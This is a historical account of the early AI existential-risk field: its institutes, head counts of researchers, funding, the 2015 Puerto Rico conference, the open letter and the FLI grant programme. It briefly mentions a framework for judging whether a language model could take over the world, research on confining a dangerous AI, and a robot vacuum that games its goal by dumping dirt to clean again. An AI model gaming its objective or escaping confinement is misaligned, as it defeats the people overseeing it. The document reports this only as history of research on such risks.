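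Baum was still running GCRI in the summer of 2026. His recent work is mostly about democracy (Baum, 2026). He now thinks that experts like him have helped weaken it by advising officials directly and leaving out ordinary citizens. In August 2026 he and four co-authors published a report on how armed forces affect catastrophic risk.

He has also kept writing about AI. In 2024 he published a seven-part framework for judging whether a large language model could take over the world. The models he assessed, which are now more than two years old, fell short on all seven parts. He considers an imminent takeover unlikely but finds the remaining uncertainty worrying.

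### The launch at Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had much better-known founders. Huw Price, a professor of philosophy at Cambridge, met Jaan Tallinn by chance. Tallinn told him that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price was impressed that someone with such practical experience of the industry took the danger so seriously. He introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, an astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, whose book on catastrophic risks, *Our Final Century*, was published in 2003.

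In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that the three men had come together "to propose a new centre". Price compared humanity's possible future with that of gorillas, which are dying out because humans control their environment, not because humans hate them. He accepted that such ideas could sound like science fiction, but he thought this made the danger worse because it could put serious researchers off the subject. He hoped Cambridge would give the subject "academic respectability".

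CSER had no premises, long-term funding or researchers when the university made this announcement, but it soon had plenty of publicity. Within a year Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers had joined its advisory board. The South China Morning Post ran a feature on the centre and its first public lecture, which the three founders gave together. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), Baum said the founders were using their influence and "the Cambridge brand" to attract attention and important people.

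Publicity about CSER reached New Zealand before the centre had hired any researchers. *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014) is a short University of Auckland blog post by someone who had discovered the centre through Rees's TED talk. It lists Hawking and Elon Musk among the centre's advisers.

### Nearly three years without researchers

After the announcement, Price contacted FHI about applying for grants together. FHI's manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then did much of the work of turning CSER into a functioning centre. Tallinn's donation paid for part of his time, as well as for lectures, workshops and fundraising. A Cambridge research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities agreed to host CSER.

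In January 2013 the two institutes applied to the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme. The application passed the first two rounds, and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to hire a full team in the spring of 2014 if it succeeded. No team arrived that year, so the application presumably failed. According to his CV, Ó hÉigeartaigh became CSER's executive director in October 2014 but kept his job at Oxford until the following April.

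CSER finally secured its grants in 2015. In *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, Ó hÉigeartaigh invited people from almost any discipline to apply by 24 April for up to four posts. A LessWrong reader who was thinking of applying found this confusing, and wondered which department the subject belonged to, which journals would publish the research, and who would supervise somebody whose field nobody else at the centre knew.

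Price answered that most of the new researchers would publish in their own fields' journals and make colleagues there more aware of the risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that outside specialists could help with supervision. He had already tried to arrange this for a researcher who wanted to study the risks of cooling the climate artificially, but the funder had rejected the proposal. FHI had faced some of the same difficulties, but its first three researchers could start within months of James Martin's gift because the money came first.

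CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, nearly three years after the launch. By August 2016, CSER reported having eight researchers (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2016). Its update for supporters named seven people apart from Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

| Researcher | Main subject in summer 2016 |
|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | Classifying possible global catastrophes |
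| Simon Beard | Population ethics and future generations |
| Adrian Currie | Extreme risk and the culture of science |
| Yang Liu | Decision theory for advanced AI |
| Catherine Rhodes | Biological risks and the governance of biotechnology |
| Julius Weitzdorfer | Law, governance and catastrophic risk |
| Bonnie Wintle | Methods for spotting new risks early |

Only Liu worked mainly on AI. Price worked with him on decision theory, and a small group was studying milestones in AI progress, so CSER's work on advanced AI risk probably came to no more than two full-time equivalents. A count of people working on AI should exclude the rest of the staff, though they are part of the history of existential risk research.

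CSER's growth then slowed. Most of its grants did not allow it to hire administrators, whom it badly needed, and all its funding was due to run out in September 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore planned to focus on raising money for later years. Early grants had favoured philosophy and social science, partly because of who the centre's leaders were, and he wanted later grants to pay for more scientists. By early 2025 the centre had a full-time team of fourteen.

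### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

Cambridge soon had a separate centre for AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which grew out of a side project at CSER and opened in October 2016. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave £10 million for the centre, which also had branches at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

The Cambridge centre planned to hire five postdoctoral researchers first, to work on technical AI safety, the likely path of AI progress, AI policy and responsible innovation, and philosophy. All these subjects have some connection with advanced AI risk, but people could work on most of them without thinking about extinction. A policy researcher might study software that hospitals already use, for instance, and a philosopher might ask what intelligence is. Perhaps one or two of the five posts belong in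 the field if only technical safety research counts, and all five do if it includes anything that might one day help.

The two centres also planned to work together on AI safety and policy, so a combined staff count may include some people twice. Both belong to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023 and studies how technology changes society.

### A famous name or a free hand

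Cambridge's name helped CSER most with people who had not previously worked on existential risk. Within a year of hiring its first researchers, the centre was running joint projects or discussions with the university's machine learning group, its international lawyers and its synthetic biologists. GCRI had no such colleagues close at hand. But the name did not bring in money quickly, and when the grants came they limited whom CSER could hire.

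GCRI could start research immediately. In 2013, two years before CSER's first researchers arrived, Baum, Barrett and Kelly Hostetler published a model of how a false alarm could lead to nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Their estimates of the yearly probability differed by several orders of magnitude, so the study was more useful for showing where the uncertainty lay than for the estimates.

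GCRI could also change direction easily. When American officials began to treat AI as a matter of national security in 2018, Baum and his colleagues spent much of their time talking to senior congressional staff. They had also spoken at the United Nations and at think tanks in Washington, so they could reach officials without being based at a university. They did not have enough money to do this full-time.

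The effect of Cambridge's name is hard to separate from the other differences. CSER also had Rees's reputation, Tallinn's money and an experienced manager from FHI, while GCRI had a research programme that few donors wanted to fund. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money, had given nearly $450,000 to GCRI, according to the EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, and over $200,000 to CSER, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. A donor who already cared about the subject apparently did not need a famous university's endorsement, though CSER may have asked for less because it had other grants.

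## How many people worked on advanced AI risk between 2010 and 2014

At the end of 2012, the institutes that studied existential risk probably paid for between three and six full-time equivalents (FTEs) of research on advanced AI risk, at most three of them technical. The field had no professional society or membership list, so any estimate has to be based on who worked where and what they worked on. This one matches the rough counts people gave at the time fairly well.

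### What people said at the time

Luke Muehlhauser gave the lowest figure, later telling Gizmodo he had found that fewer than five people in the world worked full-time on AI risk. He had assumed that what he considered the most important challenge of the century would have hundreds of millions of dollars in research funding. In April 2011, he quit his job as a network administrator in Los Angeles to become an intern at the Singularity Institute.

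Muehlhauser's figure depends on the word "full-time". The institute alone had five researchers that February, but several were mainly doing other work. At Oxford, Bostrom was also running an institute and writing about other risks. Muehlhauser was explaining why he had changed careers, and a small number made his story more compelling. Still, it is hard to name five people who would have met his standard.

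MIRI published a more careful count in 2014 or soon after. The total was equivalent to about five people working full-time, explicitly on technical research into how a smarter-than-human AI could have a good effect even while radically improving itself. Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares at MIRI and Stuart Armstrong at Oxford accounted for most of that time. The rest came from people who did such research on the side, including MIRI's unpaid associates.

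These two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the field stood still for three years. Muehlhauser counted everyone who studied the problem full-time. MIRI left out non-technical work, as well as technical work on the safety of existing or near-future systems, and said that many more people did these kinds of work.

*The AI Safety Landscape* (2016), a blog post by a MIRI donor, reports that Yudkowsky was complaining in mid-2014 that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risks from AI. The donor found the complaint "somewhat plausible", but it cannot have been literally true, since MIRI's own list included Armstrong, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* that summer.

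That September, Haggstrom (2014), a research mathematician outside the field, estimated how many people were seriously working on the control problem, meaning how to keep an intelligence explosion in line with human values. The estimate appears in *Superintelligence odds and ends IV*, part of a series of comments on Bostrom's book. He thought the number was barely in double digits, if that. He included Bostrom, so he was counting more than technical researchers, and he was presumably counting people rather than full-time equivalents (FTEs). About ten people is compatible with MIRI's five FTEs plus a few philosophers.

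Haggstrom was discussing a footnote in which Bostrom wrote that the people interested in the control problem seemed to come disproportionately from one extreme end of the intelligence distribution. Bostrom added that if the field became fashionable, it would fill up with "mediocrities and cranks". He was generalizing from about ten people, so he was mostly describing his acquaintances.

Bostrom does not seem to have published a number, though in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) he called research on the control problem a "tiny but burgeoning field". Jaan Tallinn and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to set up the Cambridge centre, do not seem to have published one either. But Tallinn told Holden Karnofsky in May 2011 that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily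 aware of it (Tallinn and Karnofsky). This is some evidence that the institutes had not overlooked safety researchers at companies.

Most of the people who gave these figures wanted the field to grow, and a low figure helped their case. Somebody defending MIRI in the online discussion *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* argued that one more person adds little to a rope that many others are pulling, but that "this is not a well-tugged rope". Bostrom made a similar argument in The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising* (2015), saying it was hard to see how three extra people or an extra million dollars would make a material difference to world peace, but that more money for the control problem would be well spent. People who argue like this have a reason to count strictly, so their figures are worth checking against a list of names.

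### The end of 2012, person by person

December 2012 is a convenient date for the check because the Singularity Institute had just turned to research and Cambridge had announced its new centre.

The number depends on what counts as research. MIRI's *AGI Impact Experts and Friendly AI Experts* distinguishes people who work on the mathematics of Friendly AI from people who try to predict how general AI will develop, how it will affect society, and how to improve the odds of a good outcome. The technical column in the table below counts only the first group, the next column counts both, and the last adds administrators. Each figure is a range of full-time equivalents (FTEs), so 0.5–1 means somebody spent between half and all of their working time on advanced AI risk.

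| Person | Employer | Technical research | Research of any kind | All paid work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 |
| Carl Shulman | Singularity Institute | 0 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Singularity Institute | 0 | 0–0.25 | 0.5–1 |
| Louie Helm and other administrators | Singularity Institute | 0 | 0 | 1–4 |
| Stuart Armstrong | FHI | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 |
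| Daniel Dewey | FHI | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 |
| Nick Bostrom | FHI | 0 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.5–0.75 |
| Vincent Müller | FHI | 0 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.25–0.5 |
| Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler | FHI | 0 | 0–0.5 | 0–0.5 |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | FHI | 0 | 0 | 0.25–1 |
| Seth Baum and Tony Barrett | GCRI | 0 | 0–0.25 | 0–0.25 |
| Nobody yet | CSER | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1.5–3** | **2.75–6.25** | **4.5–12** |

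The ranges are guesses based on each person's job and publications. The FHI names come mostly from Sandberg. The Singularity Institute names come from descriptions of its staff in 2011 and 2013, so the table could miss somebody who worked there only in 2012.

Yudkowsky's range is wide because he was still writing about rationality, including his Harry Potter story. Shulman mostly studied strategy. Muehlhauser ran the institute and did a little strategy research. The range for the other administrators is from two people spending half their time on AI to four spending all of it. The low end seems right for most of 2012, when the institute was still organising a Singularity Summit. Anna Salamon, one of its researchers in 2011, had moved to the Center for Applied Rationality.

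FHI had hired Armstrong and Dewey to work on technical AI safety, but its researchers seldom kept to one subject. Armstrong was also working with Sandberg on how a civilisation could spread between galaxies. Bostrom was directing the institute while writing *Superintelligence* and a general paper on existential risk. Müller, a philosopher who organised much of FHI's conference work on AI, had joined through a programme on future technology at the Oxford Martin School. The same programme produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's much-quoted estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. Frey and Osborne are not in the table because unemployment is not an existential risk.

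People informally involved with the institute are harder to count. A photograph in Sandberg's report shows Toby Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Owain Evans and the physicist David Deutsch at a May 2012 FHI seminar on the limits of technological progress. All four were evidently interested in the future of technology, but the count is based on the assumption that nobody was paying them to work on AI risk.

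The smaller institutes hardly affect the total. At GCRI, Baum and Barrett were modelling nuclear war. CSER had no researchers until 2015, although Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates its launch to 2013 and Sandberg dates it to 2012.

In December 2012, the field had three technical researchers, eleven researchers of any kind, and up to sixteen paid staff, counting individuals rather than full-time equivalents (FTE). Either three or sixteen would therefore have been a defensible figure for its size. Administrators make up nearly half of the highest FTE figure, so it is a poor measure of how much research was being done.

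MIRI's later count of five FTEs is a check on the technical column. It includes Fallenstein and Soares, who joined the staff only in 2014. Without them, the count falls to about three, at the top of the range for 2012. Technical research therefore grew by at least two-thirds in about two years, mainly because MIRI hired them. For comparison, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 400 FTEs for 2022, including non-technical work.

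### People the institutes did not employ

A list of staff omits people who worked on the subject independently or while employed elsewhere. Steve Omohundro, who belonged to none of the institutes, was still writing and speaking about the drives of AI systems. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, published a paper in 2012 on how to confine a dangerous AI. Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had written the book *Super-Intelligent Machines*. He debated AI safety in writing that spring with Muehlhauser, who published the exchange as the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*.

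Other people took the risk seriously but spent most of their time making AI more capable. The 2010 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook included a short section on the risks of AI and mentioned Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, but Russell's own safety research came later. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told a LessWrong interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, but his company was trying to build general AI. Both men spent almost none of their working hours on AI risk in this period.

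Machine ethics is harder to classify. Its researchers ask how a machine could make acceptable moral decisions, and by 2012 they had written several books, including *Moral Machines* by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. Their question resembles Yudkowsky's problem of giving an AI good goals, but they mostly had limited machines in mind, such as robots that look after patients, and seldom discussed what would happen if a machine could outwit its owners. Including them could easily make the head count several times larger while adding few people who were trying to prevent extinction.

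Volunteers contributed more than a count of their hours would show. At the workshop of November 2012, Yudkowsky worked with three people, including Paul Christiano, who were not on the institute's research staff. The three volunteers' week of work equals about 0.06 of an FTE over a year, yet the workshop produced what MIRI called the core result of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", one of its best-known early papers. The five workshops of 2013 add up to 79 person-weeks, or about 1.5 FTEs, if everyone stayed to the end. Some of that was staff time, but the total is still large compared with the one full-time researcher MIRI employed that year.

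If we count Omohundro, Yampolskiy, Hibbard and Christiano as a quarter of an FTE each, and add something for other volunteers and people like Russell, we get between one and two FTEs. That would raise the total for research of any kind at the end of 2012 to between about four and eight. The estimate for this group is even rougher than the one for institute staff, because nobody was paying these people for a definite share of their time.

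### Software verification

The count also leaves out computer scientists who work on verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program or chip meets its specification. Engineers use these methods where a failure could kill people or waste a great deal of money. Verification seems at first sight to be technical safety research, and far more people were working on it than on Friendly AI.

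Estimates of the field's size usually excluded related work such as verification research, partly because it is hard to judge which of that research is relevant or to find out what it costs. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), published by AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, covers organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. The estimates also leave out people who work on auditing or transparency for reasons other than existential risk.

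In an October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, Muehlhauser compared Friendly AI to autopilot software. He said that people can quickly put together a program that merely works, but have to design it differently from the start if they need guarantees about its behaviour. He also mentioned Mars robots, whose engineers prove some properties, test others, and add spare hardware in case a part fails. On this view, people with verification experience already had some of the skills the field needed.

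Yudkowsky thought such comparisons were useful mainly for people who didn't know how much work goes into checking a computer chip. A superintelligence would be harder because it could change its own code, and any one change might permanently alter its purpose. Jacob Steinhardt pointed out that Mars is an unusually easy place to make guarantees about. "Space is really nice, because there’s not that much stuff," he said in the transcript MIRI published.

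Verification also requires an existing specification, and nobody knew how to write one for Friendly AI. This seems a good enough reason to leave out the profession as a whole. The dispute was about how many people were trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, and a count that included everyone who checks flight software would not measure that.

But the exclusion makes the field look more isolated than it was. Ramana Kumar, who co-wrote with Fallenstein the paper that impressed Open Philanthropy's outside reviewer, came from software verification. People like Kumar should be counted for the time they spent on advanced AI, but in 2012 that was probably close to none, so including it would not change the totals.

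### Spending compared with AI research

Spending gives an estimate of the field's size that does not depend on job titles. FHI and MIRI, which did almost all the work in 2014, spent $1.75 million on AI safety that year, according to AI Impacts. At $100,000 a person, including office costs, that would pay for 17 or 18 people. This is above the highest total for 2012, but both institutes employed administrators and MIRI had been hiring.

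The estimate may be a little high. If FHI and MIRI each had a budget of about $1.1 million in 2014, as they did when Open Philanthropy surveyed the field, the estimate would mean that about four-fifths of their combined budget went to AI safety. That share is plausible for MIRI but rather high for FHI, which also worked on other subjects.

In the same year, the US National Science Foundation gave $184.87 million to its Information and Intelligent Systems division, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*. That was about 106 times what FHI and MIRI spent. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because only one of the division's three programmes, Robust Intelligence, was clearly about AI. The other two covered how people use computers and how to combine and manage information. Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick, who had looked at the division's 2011 budget, assumed that each programme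 received about a third. If so, Robust Intelligence had about $62 million in 2014, or 35 times what FHI and MIRI spent.

In other ways the comparison understates the gap, since the foundation was only one public funder in one country. Investors also made 160 deals to buy shares in AI companies in 2012, according to CB Insights, a company that tracks start-ups, and large technology companies had their own research budgets. The ratio for AI research as a whole was therefore probably far higher than 35 to 1, though nobody has good enough figures to say by how much.

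A funder could have changed the field cheaply, since one per cent of that division's budget would have roughly doubled the world's spending on the problem. The ratio is not a measure of how much safety research there should have been, because most AI research in 2014 concerned systems that posed no threat to humanity's survival.

### Papers about extinction and dung beetles

Bostrom counted papers rather than people to show how neglected existential risk was. In 2013 he published a chart of search results from Scopus, a database of academic publications. *Endgame Philosophy* reads the chart as showing about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. He had made a similar remark about the dung fly in 2002, but without numbers.

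*Endgame Philosophy* repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction. The ratio was 21 to 1, compared with at least 18 to 1 in Bostrom's chart, so the gap had not closed despite the growth of the institutes. But the paper objected that Bostrom had chosen a narrow term. The same database had 7,166 papers on genocide, and there is a large literature on particular dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics.

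This is a fair criticism of the claim that scholars ignore the subject, but some of the evidence is weak. JSTOR, a database mainly for the humanities and social sciences, returned 66,809 results for "human extinction" and 134,089 for "extinction". Half of all papers mentioning extinction are unlikely to be about human extinction, so the search probably picked up many papers that contain both words in different places.

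A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019), tried to make a fairer comparison. On Google Scholar, dung beetles had 1,830 results since 2018 and human extinction had 449. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the count for human extinction to 940, and adding dangers such as supervolcanoes raised it to 1,180. Excluding results that were only citations lowered the dung beetle count to 1,080, which was less than the count for the risks. But in a sample of the papers, all the dung beetle papers were about beetles, while many of the others were physics papers unrelated to human survival.

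The writer concluded that more people were paid to study dung beetles and related biology than to study human extinction, and that the beetle research was easier to publish. Both conclusions seem right. The comparison doesn't measure total effort, because governments spend a great deal on preventing disasters without writing academic papers about them. It is also a poor measure of work on AI risk, because a search for "human extinction" may find papers on asteroids but would probably miss a paper titled "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic".

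## The Future of Life Institute and the research grants of 2015

In January 2015 Elon Musk, who would help found OpenAI that December, promised the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. The sum was nearly six times what FHI and MIRI together had spent on the subject in 2014. FLI was a Boston charity less than a year old, and almost everyone in it was a volunteer. Its founders were the physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the statistics doctoral student Viktoriya Krakovna, and Jaan Tallinn, who had also helped to found the Cambridge centre. They held their opening event at MIT in May 2014.

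### Three days in Puerto Rico

FLI's first conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan. A photo caption in Sandberg's history of FHI wrongly gives the year as 2016. Tallinn paid for the conference, and CSER, which still had no researchers of its own, helped organise it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee, none of whom worked at MIRI or FHI. Nine were AI researchers or ran AI companies, including all three founders of DeepMind, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Computer scientists were probably more willing to accept an invitation from these people than from Eliezer Yudkowsky.

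The group photo shows 79 people. About a dozen came from MIRI, FHI and CSER, among them Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Huw Price. Nobody came from GCRI. The rest included Ilya Sutskever (then at Google), the presidents of two of the main professional associations for AI research, several economists and lawyers, and Vernor Vinge, who had predicted the Singularity 22 years earlier.

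The organisers wanted people to speak candidly, so they kept journalists out and did not let anyone share another person's talk or remarks without permission. Professors could presumably then discuss superintelligence seriously without being reported in the press. Each half-day session had a few short talks and then a panel, with free time on the beach between sessions. The organisers scheduled economics first and left questions about machines' goals until the second afternoon, when Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

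Soares later described the conference as the point when academics began to take the risks seriously, according to the *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. The discussions were private, so outsiders cannot tell how many people changed their minds there, though they can more easily check what the participants signed afterwards.

### The open letter

Shortly after the conference, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories observed that AI researchers had mostly worked on techniques that could serve any purpose, and recommended more research on making AI systems do what people want. By the end of the year, more than 8,600 people had signed, including Stephen Hawking and the three best-known researchers in deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The letter does not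 contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence".

The letter came with a list of research priorities, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) also published as an article under the same title. Dewey worked at FHI, and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI was one of many people who commented on the draft. Most of the short-term priorities were unsurprising, such as forecasting which jobs computers will take over, deciding who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone, and working out whether a ban on autonomous weapons is practical.

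For computer scientists, Russell and his colleagues divided the work into four problems:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its specification.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification does not also do something unwanted.
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

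"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates validity with a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to suck up as much dirt as possible. The robot can repeatedly empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt. A proof that it achieves its goal would not help, because the goal should have been a clean floor.

The long-term priorities concerned systems that surpass people at most mental tasks. One priority was to find ways to verify systems that rewrite themselves, which included the difficulty behind MIRI's Löbian obstacle. Only a handful of people had worked on that problem before it appeared in the magazine of the main American AI society.

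A fair criticism of the letter is that it tied ordinary reliability research to fears about extinction, so a signature did not show which of the two a person cared about. Oren Etzioni signed, and the following year he ran the survey that challenged Bostrom's evidence about when superintelligence would arrive. Musk said he was giving the money because leading researchers were "saying that AI safety is important", but some of them may have been thinking of self-driving cars. FLI's call for proposals, issued later in January, was much less restrained. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) stated that human-level AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

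Russell and colleagues justified combining short-term and long-term research by arguing that methods for proving ordinary software reliable would also remove many possible faults from a far more powerful system. They compared long-term research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. They also pointed out that confident experts can be badly wrong, as when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

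The argument about shared methods applies to verification but hardly to unemployment or traffic law. The insurance argument justifies some spending, but nobody in 2015 could promise that the research would help, whereas an insurance policy pays out after a fire. Still, the combination was a sensible way to approach academics, and Jacob Steinhardt had recommended something similar to MIRI a year earlier.

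### The competition

FLI announced Musk's gift on 15 January and opened a grant competition a week later. It planned to award about $6 million in the first round and keep the other $4 million for whatever turned out to be most promising. Proposals had to aim to make AI more reliable or more beneficial, not just more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still be useful if AI became far more capable than it was then.

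Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words by 1 March. A panel read these and invited the best candidates to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals, and a final panel met in late June to rank them and adjust the budgets. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 16 reviewers and about 300 applicants, who asked for $105 million in total.

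On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight. It put the total at $7.1 million, although the awards in its annual report add up to $6.7 million. The median award was $125,000.

| Recipient | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI strategy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Giving AI human values | $342,727 |
| Benya Fallenstein, MIRI | Keeping superintelligence in line with human interests | $250,000 |
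| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Acting safely in situations the designers did not foresee | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Seth Baum, GCRI | Ways that people could build superintelligence, and how to make them safer | $100,000 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | Managing the economic effects of AI | $76,318 |
| Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research | Teaching AI human-like concepts and values | $20,000 |

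MIRI, GCRI and the joint centre received about $1.9 million, or 28% of the money. GCRI's $100,000 grant equalled most of its usual annual budget. Most of the rest went to university computer scientists, many of whom had never worked with any of the institutes.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that FLI had to spend $2 million of Musk's money in each of three years. If FLI funded a one-year project, it would have money left over in the second and third years that it could not use to fund more projects in the first. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, which paid for shorter projects and for good proposals that would otherwise not have been funded. Its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

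Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy's staff later thought the ten would probably not have advanced without his support.

To fund many projects, FLI told finalists that a request for $100,000 was more likely to succeed than one for $250,000, and it allowed universities to keep no more than 15% for overheads. These terms led some applicants to consider withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading universities did disappear between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why the winners included little work on deep learning, which turned out to be the most important kind of AI.

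### Learning what people want, and asking when

A technical grant of $227,212 went to Owain Evans at Oxford. An AI could learn what people value by watching what they choose, but existing methods assumed that people always choose what is best for them. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes his plan to drop this assumption and allow for procrastination, impulsiveness and poor planning.

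Evans worked on this with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman at Stanford. In one of their examples, a person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A program that treats every choice as a true preference might conclude that the person prefers doughnuts. Their program also allows for the possibility that people give in to temptation or don't know which shops are open, and looks for the combination of preferences, beliefs and weaknesses that best explains the route. Volunteers who were shown the same choices explained them much as the program did. These were toy problems with a few shops on a map, and they left open whether the method could ever capture all of human values.

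Katja Grace received $49,310 for AI Impacts, a strategy research project that later published figures on the field's funding. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this grant and a smaller one from FHI would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

In 2016 Grace and several colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, with support from FLI, FHI and Open Philanthropy. This was a better sample than Bostrom and Müller's. The 352 who replied, about a fifth of those invited, collectively gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. When asked a nearly identical question, when machines would be able to do every job, they gave a date more than 70 years later. The survey was therefore little help in predicting when human-level AI would arrive. It was more useful as evidence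 that ordinary AI researchers did not dismiss the danger, since the median respondent put a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

### From award to work

FLI made the first payments on 1 September 2015 and had paid out about $2.6 million by the end of the year. Very little of the research happened that year, because universities take months to process a grant and hire someone. AI Impacts assumed that the winners spent nothing in 2015, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Counting the grants in the year they were announced therefore dates the field's growth about a year too early.

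The assumption does not fit every project. Evans and his colleagues put their paper online in December 2015, less than four months after the first payment, so they had probably started before they won the grant. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after a year and a half, it became more worried that some researchers had described their existing work as safety research and carried on as before.

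By then the winners had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly. They were less impressed by the six projects on policy and strategy. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work anyway.

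These were tentative judgments by people with an interest in the result. Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the programme, and Daniel Dewey had helped FLI run it before he moved to Open Philanthropy. But Open Philanthropy admitted doubts about more than a third of the projects, which a funder would be unlikely to do if it were trying to make itself look good. It also noted a benefit beyond the published papers. Partly because of the open letter, the US National Science Foundation consulted Russell, who argued for including similar language on safety in one of its calls for proposals.

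The one-year grants ended in August 2016 and the longer ones in August 2018. AI Impacts had warned that so many grants ending together could leave the field short of money. FLI held a second round in 2018, but awarded only about $2 million, to ten researchers. MIRI and FHI hardly needed the money, since Open Philanthropy had by then given each of them far more than FLI had. A computer scientist whose only safety funding came from the first round was in a weaker position and could easily go back to other work.

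### Asilomar and later campaigns

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. All three founders of the Cambridge centre took part, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). FLI published 23 principles from a longer draft list, keeping those that at least 90% of participants supported. One principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another is that planning for existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact. The organisers had left that subject out of the 2015 letter. The principles were voluntary, and FLI could not enforce them.

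FLI has since moved from funding research towards campaigning, though it announced a $25 million grant programme in 2021. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In September 2025 it released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, about twelve times as many as signed the 2015 letter. By 2026 FLI had more than 35 full-time staff and described itself as the world's oldest AI think tank, although MIRI was founded 14 years earlier.

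## How Open Philanthropy became the field's largest funder

Open Philanthropy gave $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, while Elon Musk gave $10 million. Less than two years later, Open Philanthropy promised $30 million to OpenAI alone, and no other donor to the field was giving on that scale. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had advised donors in 2012 not to support the Singularity Institute, then the main charity working on AI risk.

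### GiveWell and Good Ventures

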